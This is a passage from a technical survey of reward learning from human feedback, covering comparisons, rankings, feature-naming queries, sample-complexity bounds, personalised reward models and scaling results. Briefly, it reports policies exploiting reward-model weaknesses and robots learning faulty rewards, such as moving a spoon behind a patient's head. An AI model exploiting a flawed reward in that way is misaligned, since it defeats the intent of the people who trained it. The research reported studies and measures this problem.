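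For example, take a fourth drive, D, that follows close behind the slow car, with a speed of 1 and a gap of 1. A cautious passenger who demonstrates B reveals that B is at least as good as A, C and D. The weight on the gap must therefore be positive and larger than the weight on speed, but the passenger might still dislike speed. Comparing A with D shows that the passenger likes speed, because the two drives differ only in speed and the passenger prefers A. If we draw the two weights as an arrow on a plane, the demonstration narrows its possible directions from 360 degrees to 135, and a full set of comparisons narrows them to 45.

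Without D, comparisons would have no advantage, because every comparison between A, B and C tests only whether the gap matters more than speed, and demonstrating B already shows that. To exclude such cases, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison is not implied by the other kind of feedback. Corrections do worse than comparisons only if drives can start from different situations, so in this example they would do equally well.

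The propositions also assume a linear reward, a person who never makes mistakes and a learner that eventually sees every useful pair. In a small grid world with two features, the ranking changed when each kind of feedback was limited to five queries, and demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most. One demonstration compares the chosen action with every alternative at each step, whereas a comparison adds a single constraint. Comparisons needed 15 to 20 queries to become similarly precise. Like Skalse and colleagues, Larian and colleagues recommend gathering answers in several environments, because even unlimited answers from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous.

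Which pairs were compared also mattered in their experiments. In a grid world with lava, the robot learned a better reward from randomly chosen emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons, although stops are weaker feedback in theory. The stops tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

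## How much data a more complex reward model needs

Statistical learning theory describes the trade-off between a reward model's flexibility and its need for data by splitting the model's error into two parts.

### Approximation and estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best reward function in the model class. Even after a million answers, a learner limited to weighted sums of speed and gap would misjudge the passenger who minds speed only when another car is close. Estimation error is the additional error from having too few answers to find the best function in the class. It shrinks as answers accumulate and tends to be larger for larger classes, because more functions fit the same answers.

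Here is an invented example. One model of a passenger has seven parameters, and another has the same seven plus 43 more. After n comparisons, their errors are

7 parameters: 0.10 + 0.5 × 7/n

50 parameters: 0.02 + 0.5 × 50/n

The first number in each line is the approximation error and the rest is the estimation error.

| Comparisons | Error with 7 parameters | Error with 50 parameters |
|---|---|---|
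| 50 | 0.170 | 0.520 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.270 |
| 269 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 0.045 |

The small model is better with fewer than about 269 comparisons, and the large model is better with more. If the passenger gives richer answers, each as informative as three comparisons, the large model becomes better at about 90 answers. With 150 answers, the learner should choose the small model if they are plain comparisons and the large one if they are richer. Richer answers can justify the more complex model because they act as more data, and 450 plain comparisons would justify it just as well.

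This assumes that the richer answers help with all 50 parameters. If they inform only the seven that both models share, both errors fall by the same amount and the crossing stays at 269. The time per answer matters too. If a richer answer takes three times as long as a comparison, the large model needs as much of the passenger's time as before to overtake the small one. With the savings that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured for word rankings, it would need a little over half as much.

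How much data the large model needs to catch up also depends heavily on the small model's approximation error. If that error were 0.03 instead of 0.10, the large model would need 2,150 comparisons, or about 717 of the richer answers.

### The bound for linear rewards

The estimation error in the example is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of answers. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a bound of this form for linear rewards with known features. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the learner uses maximum likelihood, then with probability at least 1 − δ

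‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C × √[ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ̂, θ* | the estimated weights and the person's true weights |
| d | the number of features |
| n | the number of comparisons |
| δ | the accepted probability that the bound fails |
| Σ | the average of x xᵀ over all compared pairs, where x is the difference between the two examples' feature lists |
| ‖v‖ | √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v), where I is the identity matrix |
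| λ | any positive number, which keeps the measure meaningful if the pairs never vary in some direction |
| B, L | upper limits on the length of θ and of a feature list |
| γ | 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) |
| C | a constant that does not depend on the other quantities |

If the compared pairs vary in every direction, the bound also holds with λ = 0. The square of the left side is then the average squared error in the reward differences between the compared pairs. This error falls in proportion to d/n, so a model with 50 features needs about seven times as many comparisons as one with seven features to reach the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues add that no better rate is possible in general, by a known type of lower-bound argument.

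The quantity γ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a reward difference of LB. As LB grows from 1 to 3, 1/γ² rises from 26 to 490. The bound is therefore looser for strong preferences, which lead to fewer informative mistakes.

This bound does not limit regret. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it receives. They propose a pessimistic learner instead, which picks the option with the highest worst-case reward across all the weights that are plausible given the data. In the same problem, its regret falls in proportion to 1/√n.

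People often judge the same example in several pairs, which makes their answers statistically dependent. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) account for this in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* and still find that a number of comparisons proportional to d is enough for a given set of examples.

### Two ways to learn from a ranking

Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to people who rank K examples at a time according to the Plackett–Luce model. One of two ways a learner can use such a ranking is to maximise the probability of the whole ranking. This probability is 0.32 for the cautious passenger who ranks B over C over A.

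The other way is to split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat each as a separate comparison. The same ranking becomes "B over C", "C over A" and "B over A", with probabilities 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73, which multiply to 0.28. But the three are not independent, since the first two imply the third. Treating them as independent assigns a 21% probability to circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. OpenAI nevertheless used splitting for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained to follow instructions.

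With n now counting rankings, and Σ averaging over every pair in every ranking, the bounds are

whole ranking: C × √[ K⁴(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ], with γ = e^(−4LB)

split into pairs: C × √[ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ], with γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−2LB) + e^(2LB))

Zhu and colleagues think that the factor K⁴, which makes long rankings look worse than short ones in the first bound, comes from a loose proof. They also show that the whole-ranking method is the more precise of the two when there is enough data. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, its error was smaller as the data grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

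Neither bound shrinks as K grows, so neither is evidence that a ranking is worth more than one comparison. A factor like the three in the invented example needs other support, such as experiments or Saha and Gopalan's result on ranking separate items.

### Why the number of parameters can mislead

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on comparisons alone, using 700 human answers for each of several simulated robot tasks. By the d/n rule, that should be far too few. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer, so 700 answers took less than an hour. Across all the experiments with real people, which included video games, between 30 minutes and five hours of feedback per task was enough to learn most of the tasks, even though it covered less than 1% of what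 the machine did.

Earlier researchers asked people to compare whole trajectories and fitted rewards that were linear in hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons. Because their clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time. They therefore got enough data for a more complex model by collecting quicker answers rather than richer ones.

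They also limited how freely the network could fit the answers. They averaged several networks, each trained on a different resample of the data, and set aside about 37% of the answers for validation. A penalty on large weights kept the error on those answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. The true rewards in the robot tasks were at most quadratic in the features, so the network had to find a simple function within a large class.

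An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, goes further and sets many weights to exactly zero. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove that if only k of the d features matter, the best possible rate improves from d/n to k ln(d/k)/n. Under some conditions on the data, the L1 penalty comes close to this rate, even if nobody knows in advance how many features matter or which ones. If only five of the 50 features in the invented example matter and the constant 0.5 still applies, the 50-parameter model's estimation error falls to 0.5 × 11.5/n. It then overtakes the seven-parameter model after about 28 comparisons, which reduces the data needed by more than richer answers did.

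Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on a one-billion-parameter language model, training only a final layer of 2,048 weights on people's choices between responses. The penalty raised accuracy on new choices by at least 3%. On one dataset it kept about 92 weights when the learner had 800 comparisons and about 154 when it had 3,200, so the model grew more complex as the data grew. When the team trained the whole language model, the gain was only 0.9%. People can give the learner similar information directly by naming the feature that decided their choice.

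Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which other researchers trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among just 80 images. On new images it scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some reward models, such as Gaussian processes, have no fixed number of parameters.

The eluder dimension measures complexity without counting parameters. It is the length of the longest sequence of drives in which each new drive's reward could still surprise a learner who has been told roughly correct rewards for all the earlier ones. For linear rewards it is about d. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) describe a learner that asks a person about a drive only if the remaining candidate rewards differ on it. They prove that the number of questions grows at most with the square of the eluder dimension and does not grow with the number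 of practice drives, which can be far larger. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true reward.

### Features learned from other people

A new user need not supply all the data for a complex model if other people have already supplied most of it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, split the reward for a response y to a prompt x into two parts:

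r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

The features φ come from a shared neural network, and each person has their own weights w. The network learns φ from many raters' comparisons, each labeled with an anonymous rater ID. Fitting the model to a new user leaves φ fixed and estimates only w, which has 32 parameters even if the shared network has billions.

A Google DeepMind study used a two-billion-parameter language model and about 61,000 training comparisons from simulated users. Each user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features without seeing these properties. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. With 30 comparisons from each, it did well enough to replace a generic reward model.

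Three alternatives did worse with the same ten answers. One was a larger personal model, which fed the user's weights into a network with three or five hidden layers. It performed poorly, probably because ten answers were too few for it. Another fitted personal weights to features from a model that ignored who gave each answer, and it did no better than using no personal model. The third put the ten answers in the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, and their predictions were no better than chance.

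The simulation favoured this design because the simulated users never made mistakes and their preferences were weighted sums of features. A harder test used eight or ten existing reward models, all trained on human data, as the users. With 50 comparisons from each new user, the model with shared features matched or beat a generic model in most cases.

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the estimation error when m raters each answer n comparisons. For large m, its main term is proportional to

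√[ ln(N/δ) × (W/n + V) / m ]

W is the average variation in the model's loss within one rater's answers, and V is the variation in average loss between raters. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the model class, which measures the size of the class. Because N appears inside a logarithm, squaring it at most doubles the logarithmic factor. More answers per rater reduce only the first term in the round brackets, so with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many answers each rater gives.

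If W and V are equal, for example, 1,000 raters making one comparison each give a bound about seven times lower than ten raters making 100 each. But in practice, the learner needs several answers from each rater to estimate that rater's weights. If everyone has the same preferences, distinguishing between users doesn't reduce a model's approximation error and generally requires more data.

Several other methods combine a large shared part with a small personal one. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of basic reward functions from existing users, then fits only the proportions in which to mix them for each new user. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model with one matrix that all users share and a separate matrix for each user. Such designs are appealing because companies could expect to have little data on each user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for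 example, tests a method for adapting to new users on 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each, far too few to train a separate neural reward for each person.

### Scaling with plain comparisons

Language models are the clearest example of complex rewards learned from plain comparisons. A pretrained model already represents much of what distinguishes one text from another, so it has less to learn from the comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on 26 million pairs of responses with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the Qwen3-based models' average scores on seven benchmarks.

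| Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 79.3 |

With this much data, every increase in model size helped. Better data also made up for smaller size, since the smallest model nearly matched the company's previous 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 71.2. Variants of that older model with modified loss functions had lower average scores than the original.

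People in this project compared responses and, for a small part of the data, also checked and corrected notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain. Language models then labelled further pairs, using the human-labelled examples as a guide. The reward models still learned only from which response was better, so the richer human input improved the quality of the comparisons without changing their form. Liu and colleagues attribute their results to both this curation and the amount of data.

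More comparisons bring diminishing returns once a machine optimises the learned reward. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the answers to the comparisons and served as the true reward. They then generated up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, picked the one with the highest learned reward and measured its true reward.

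Each reward model's best result over different numbers of generated responses rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line, although ln M fitted almost as well at 99.0%. The pattern remained after adding Bradley–Terry noise that reversed about a third of the answers. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), tripling the data from 10,000 to 30,000 comparisons would raise it by only 6%, and so would replacing the 10,000 comparisons with answers each worth three comparisons.

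Aouad and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. If rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best of 2M responses exceeds the average by at most about s√(2 ln 2M). This limit would hold even if people gave every response an exact score, so richer answers about the same responses could not raise it. The model assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance and that data on one response give no information about similar ones. Choosing pairs as the answers come in, as Asghari and colleagues did, might do better.

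The amount of optimisation also matters. In the theory, the gain is limited by how far the trained model may move from its original behaviour, and Aouad and colleagues recommend letting this distance grow with ln M. Stronger models may also exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their judgements, quality peaked at about training step 130 for an eight-billion-parameter model and about step 320 for a four-billion-parameter model.

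### The structure of the comparisons

A reward model can also learn more from the same number of comparisons if the examples are usefully related. A language model usually writes each response independently, but *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) has it write a tree of responses. Responses on the same branch share their opening text and then diverge, so comparing them isolates the effect of the part that differs.

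The team built one dataset of each kind for conversation, mathematics problems and dialogue summaries, with about 20,000 comparisons in each. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons in place of human annotators. The team then trained a language model with each reward model and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. The tree version won 74% of the time in conversation, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summaries, an average of 65%. Because GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, its biases could partly explain these figures, but the tree version also did better in a separate check against ground-truth labels. Annotators would also have less to read, because the tree responses were 21% shorter on average, not counting their shared openings.

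The tree's advantage over independent responses depends on the task. Qiu and colleagues represent what the reward model has learned as a network in which some links come from comparisons and others from similarities between texts that the language model already captures. Uncertainty about how two responses compare builds up along the path between them. The tree does better when the possible responses are very diverse and the similarity links are unreliable, which the team associates with having few comparisons. If the responses are as diverse but the similarity links are almost certain, independent responses do better. For less diverse tasks, the two perform about equally in theory. Even at best, the tree reduces uncertainty by a factor that grows only like ln n / ln ln n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, that factor is about 4 if we ignore constants.

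## Asking which feature decided a choice

Two examples usually differ in several ways, so a comparison does not show which difference mattered to the person. Making the examples more alike reduces this ambiguity, and so can asking the person directly. Basu and colleagues designed a query in which a person sees two drives and says which one they prefer and which feature is most responsible for that preference.

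### The answer model for a named feature

For the choice between the drives, the learner uses the Bradley–Terry formula. For the named feature, it assumes

P(feature f) = exp(β′ θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β′ θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two drives in feature f, θ_f is the feature's weight, and β′ measures how reliably people name features, separately from how reliably they compare drives.

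The formula makes sense only for positive weights. If a passenger strongly dislikes a feature, its weight is negative, and the formula makes that feature the least likely answer. When Basu and colleagues estimated β′ from real answers, they used the absolute value of each weighted difference, which avoids the problem.

The learner then multiplies the two probabilities:

P(choice, feature) = P(choice) × P(feature)

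This assumes that the two answers are independent for a given set of weights. Basu and colleagues call this a design choice. Under this assumption, a person can misjudge which drive is better and still name the right feature.

For example, suppose drives A and B also differ in smoothness. A has a speed of 3, a gap of 1 and a smoothness of 1, while B has a speed of 1, a gap of 3 and a smoothness of 3. The learner assigns equal probability to three kinds of passenger, and both reliability coefficients are 1. The passenger answers "B, because of the gap".

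| Candidate | Weights on speed, gap, smoothness | P("B") | P("gap") | Belief after "B" | Belief after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Comfort-minded | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Hurried | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The choice of B doesn't distinguish the safety-minded passenger from the comfort-minded one, because B is better on both counts. The named feature makes the safety-minded candidate 2.2 times as likely as the comfort-minded one. In this example, a well-chosen second comparison could provide the same evidence. If two drives had equal speed, and one had 2 more units of gap but 2 fewer of smoothness, choosing the larger gap would also favour the safety-minded candidate by a factor of 2.2.

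The independence assumption can produce odd inferences. Suppose the passenger answers "B, because of speed", although A is the faster drive. Most listeners would conclude that the passenger dislikes speed. The learner can only treat the choice as a possible mistake by a passenger who likes speed, and it assigns the hurried candidate the highest probability, 0.37. Basu and colleagues mention, but did not adopt, an alternative that makes a feature a probable answer only if it agrees with the choice.

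### Simulated and real drivers

The simulated car had seven features, including closeness to the road's edge, alignment with the road, keeping to the right lane and not reversing. The team tested 20 true rewards and allowed the learner up to 40 queries, which it selected by volume removal.

With users who never made mistakes, queries that asked for a feature did significantly better than plain comparisons on all four measures, but by very different margins. The F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, was 374 for the probability the learner gave to the true weights. It was only 10 for regret and 5 for how closely the learner's best guess matched the true weights. The feature answers made the learner much more confident in the true weights, but improved the car's driving by less.

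Feature questions also helped when simulated users made mistakes, but this second test does not isolate the questions' effect, because the team also gave users a different reliability for comparisons in each condition, based on a pilot study. In a further test, the learner assumed a β′ of 2.5 while users' actual reliability in naming features varied. Results ranged from those of plain comparisons, when users named features at random, to those of perfect users. Random feature answers therefore did little harm, at least when the comparisons contained no mistakes.

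The ten participants were students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 queries of each type and could skip questions they were unsure about. They chose the drives learned with feature questions 74% of the time, and rated those drives significantly higher on matching what they wanted and on whether they would like to ride in the car. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 6.3 to the statement that feature questions had improved their ability to compare drives.

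The pilot study's higher β alongside feature questions (5.65 against 1.6) somewhat supports that impression. The algorithm had picked pairs that differed in very few features, to make the feature answers more useful. A larger reward difference between the drives would not explain the higher β, which already allows for it. But people may have made fewer mistakes because they had fewer features to weigh, an effect the Bradley–Terry formula ignores. If so, a learner could get some of the benefit from plain comparisons between such pairs. Later work by Merker, Walker and Bobu also suggests this, since their robot improved plain comparisons by directing them at particular features.

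### When people don't know

Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature question produced a second surprise. They skipped the question when all seven features were about equally likely answers, each with a probability within 0.066 of one in seven, a rule based on another pilot study. The table gives results after 40 queries for one true reward, averaged over 100 runs.

| Condition | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of similar weights |
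|---|---|---|
| Users must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Users may skip, but the learner does not plan for it | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Users may skip, and the learner plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Skipping helped because it removed answers that were mostly noise. A learner that planned for skips did about as badly as one that asked no feature questions, even though planning should have helped it avoid questions that users would not answer. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal works poorly with this more realistic user model. If they are right, a different rule for choosing queries might fix the problem. A more accurate answer model does not guarantee better learning when the learner also uses it to decide what to ask.

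### What the driving study supports

Both learners fitted the same seven linear weights, so the study supports the efficiency claim but does not test the justification claim. The efficiency comparison was uneven because the learners had the same number of queries but not the same number of questions or minutes. Twenty queries with a feature question contain 40 questions, so a fairer baseline would have been 40 comparisons, or as many as participants could answer in the same time. Basu and colleagues do not give answer times, so the study does not show whether the extra question was worth a person's time.

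The method also depends on features that the designer has listed and can explain to users. Drivers understand speed and lane position, but a quantity computed inside a neural network may have no name for them to pick.

### Features that people leave unmentioned

Peng and colleagues obtain two further kinds of information from a pair of examples. First, they ask for a preference on each feature, such as whether the colour of one mushroom is better than the colour of the other. Their reward is a sum of terms, one for each feature, so each answer can train that feature's term through the Bradley–Terry formula. Training minimises a weighted average of the loss on whole mushrooms and the loss on single features, and equal weights worked best.

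Second, they ask people which features were important, and the learner creates extra comparisons by swapping the values of the other features between the two options. Swapping is safe only if the features the person mentions outweigh all the others together. Suppose a passenger has a weight of 0.4 on gap and 0.3 each on speed and smoothness, and one drive is better by 2 on all three. The passenger prefers that drive and mentions only the gap. If the learner swaps the other two features, the drive is still better by 2 on gap but worse by 2 on both speed and smoothness. The learner records it as preferred, although its reward is now 0.4 lower than the other drive's.

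Such mistakes are less likely when few features matter, which is also when the method helped most. In the mushroom task, mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, and simulated users cared about one, three or all six. Feature preferences and swapping each reduced the number of comparisons needed for an accurate reward, and combining them worked best.

The flight-booking task had eight features and 20 reward functions, each with descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. One person wanted "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features, and the lists were accurate enough that the method kept its advantage over plain comparisons.

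The team then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each kind of query, and each person answered 30 queries. Their answers produced the same pattern as the simulations. People who gave a preference on every feature took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. People who also described the important features showed neither effect, but the groups were small. With 12 people per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about as large as the standard deviation between people.

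Participants also answered according to reward functions the researchers gave them, so they knew exactly which features mattered. The study shows that people can accurately report which features matter when they know, but not that they know this about their own preferences. Basu and colleagues' drivers taught the car their own preferences, which is a harder test.

### Language models as interpreters

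In the flight task, a language model matched people's words to a list of features. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use this step while a machine is running. A person corrects a car or a robot arm by hand and at the same time says something like "Stay away from the cones!" For each feature, the language model estimates whether the remark concerns it, by how much its weight should shift (μ), and how certain that shift is. The weight then changes by

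(σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the physical correction changed the feature. σ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large when the remark is about something other than the feature. With Λ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the feature's weight changes by 0.2ΔΦ + 0.8μ, so the words have more influence than the physical correction. With Λ = 1 and σ² = 4, it changes by 0.8ΔΦ + 0.2μ, so the physical correction has more influence. If Λ is 100 because the remark is about something else, the weight hardly changes.

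The team compared the full method with two simpler ones in simulation. The table shows the error in the learned weights for the robot arm and for a car on a road with a cone and a puddle.

| Information used | Error, robot arm | Error, car |
|---|---|---|
| Physical correction | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Physical correction and which features the remark concerns | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Physical correction, relevant features and estimated shift | 0.044 | 0.076 |

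Knowing which features mattered halved the error for the car but barely reduced it for the arm. For the arm, nearly all of the improvement came from the estimated size and direction of the shift, which a feature's name does not convey. The lowest error for the car is uncertain because it varied widely with the wording of the remark.

In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, the full method learned more accurate weights than physical corrections alone or a version that updated the weights only from language. Participants found it more understandable than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. The reward was again linear, with at most six known driving features, so these results are also about efficiency.

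In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used similar information to train a neural reward. A robot arm learned how to hand over a mug from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Nineteen numbers described the situation, including the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. A language model marked the numbers that mattered for each instruction, and training penalised the network if its reward changed when an irrelevant number changed. A network that received the instruction only as an extra input needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to become similarly accurate. On demonstrations that two experts gave with a real arm, the penalty reduced regret by 45%.

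These results come closer to supporting the justification claim, because information about which features were relevant let a flexible reward be learned from much less data. But every method in the experiment used a neural reward. A linear reward over a few good features might have done as well with even less data.

Given clear instructions, the language model marked every number that mattered, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", 47% were irrelevant, and it missed 9% of those that mattered. Deleting every unmarked number worked poorly with these imperfect labels, whereas the penalty still allowed the network to use an unmarked number if the demonstrations gave enough evidence that it mattered.

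### Reasons without a list of features

People can also give reasons when the designer has no list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a written reason to each comparison. A neural network turns each robot trajectory into a list of numbers, and a fixed language model turns the reason into a list of the same length, which defines a direction. The method splits the trajectory's list into a part along that direction and a remainder. In the version that did best in the test below, training pushes the first part to predict the person's choice by itself and the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward.

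To test the method, the team simulated a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so within each task colour predicted the choice as well as size did. The team then swapped the colours and counted how many choices each reward model predicted correctly.

| Training data and method | Picking | Placing |
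|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons and reasons, method adapted from Peng and colleagues | 62% | 80% |
| Comparisons and reasons, new method | 82% | 94% |

The adapted method trained the network to score the preferred trajectory higher on the stated reason as well, which hardly helped. The new method worked better because "the cube is larger" accompanied red cubes in one task and blue cubes in the other, so only size could explain both. It still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, its accuracy on picking rose to 91%, while the other methods improved only slightly. In a version with four tasks, however, comparisons alone did better on one task, at 91% against 86% for the new method.

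The reasons supplied information that the comparisons lacked, because more comparisons of the same kind could not have separated size from colour within a task. Comparisons with more varied colours would also have supplied it. A computer generated the reasons and every one was correct, whereas real people may mention a reason that did not decide their choice, or give different reasons for similar choices.

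### Several preferences instead of one

The strongest evidence from real robots comes from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Annotators watched two videos of a robot and compared them on several criteria, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene. In one task, the robot had to put toast on a plate. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might pick it up with the gripper, which is unhygienic. An overall preference between them is hard to give and hard to interpret. Annotators chose their own criteria for this task. They made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, using 41 different names for the criteria.

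The reward model is a fine-tuned vision-language model with four billion parameters. It takes the name of a criterion and returns a score for it. The robot's control program receives a target for each score instead of a single total. The table shows average success over four real tasks, with 20 trials per method in each task.

| Human answers | Average success |
|---|---|
| One overall preference per pair, same number of pairs | 33% |
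| One overall preference per pair, about as many answers in total | 34% |
| Preferences on several criteria | 75% |

This experiment addresses the question of time that the driving study left open. Annotators gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast when they judged several criteria, because they watched the videos only once for all the criteria. The method in the second row of the table therefore took more of the annotators' time and still did far worse. For one of the four tasks, folding shorts, the team collected slightly fewer overall preferences but still spent longer on them than on the richer answers.

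Overall preferences give the learner no labels for separate scores, so the richer answers made the more complex reward model possible. The robot performed better with that model, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from clearer answers and how much came from a control program that could use each score separately. In one simulated task, overall preferences already led to 79% success and the richer answers led to 84%, a difference within the margin of error.

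Time savings can be much smaller. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people told a robot in words how its movement should change. The method was 11.3% more time-efficient than learning from comparisons, and people rated it 23.9% higher.

In these methods, the designer or the annotators choose the criteria. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead describes FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the list of features after each typed correction. The model can remove a feature that no longer matters, widen "distance to the laptop" to cover all electronic devices, or add a missing feature. The robot then learns the weights of a linear reward from demonstrations.

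In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible result. Asking the language model for a complete new list in one step gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve people who tried FLEX on a simulated robot arm rated it significantly higher on task performance and on understanding their intent than a system that could only add features.

The researchers had set those participants' goals, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model can infer the reason behind such a correction because most people share it. The researchers acknowledge that common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a robot most needs to learn from its user. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If someone tells the robot to stay even further from the laptop, the system uses the remark to decide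 whether the laptop matters, but not to increase its weight.

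## Learning features the model lacks

A passenger can't name a feature that isn't on the list. If their reward depends on something that no listed feature measures, the learner may also get the weights on the listed features wrong.

Suppose a passenger who gets carsick likes speed but dislikes the jolts when the car takes bends fast. Their true reward is speed − 2 × jolts. The learner measures only speed and the gap to other cars, and the gap is the same in all four drives below.

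| Drive | Speed | Jolts | True reward | Reward learned on winding roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding road, fast | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Winding road, slow | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Straight road, fast | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Straight road, slow | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If every comparison comes from winding roads, the passenger picks the slow drive 88% of the time, and a weight of −1 on speed reproduces that figure. More answers would only make the learner more certain that this passenger dislikes speed. The car would choose the slow drive on a straight road, and the regret would be 3 − 1 = 2.

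Comparisons from straight roads would expose the error but not remove it. On the straight road, the passenger picks the fast drive 88% of the time. That pair of drives has the same speeds and gaps as the pair on the winding road, so any function of these two features makes the same prediction for both. With equal numbers of each pair, the best prediction is 50%, and a neural network that receives only speed and gap would do no better than a reward with two weights. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the choice of features limits what a learner can represent, however flexibly the reward combines them.

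A larger model can help only if it also receives measurements it can use to compute the jolts, such as the steering angle and speed at each moment. If the car records no such measurements, someone has to add a sensor.

### Rewards that fit the answers for the wrong reason

The learner in this example shows causal confusion, which means it relies on a property that merely accompanies what the person cares about. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this can happen even when the inputs contain everything the true reward depends on. They trained neural reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task that a program generated from a known true reward. They then trained one robot with the learned reward and another with the true one.

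| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failures higher than the successful behaviour, so the robots' training was not at fault. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front in the data, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth. That distance becomes negative beyond the mouth, so the reward favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

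A set of 324 trajectories has exactly 52,326 possible pairs. If the data consisted of all those pairs, the 52,326 comparisons covered only 324 trajectories.

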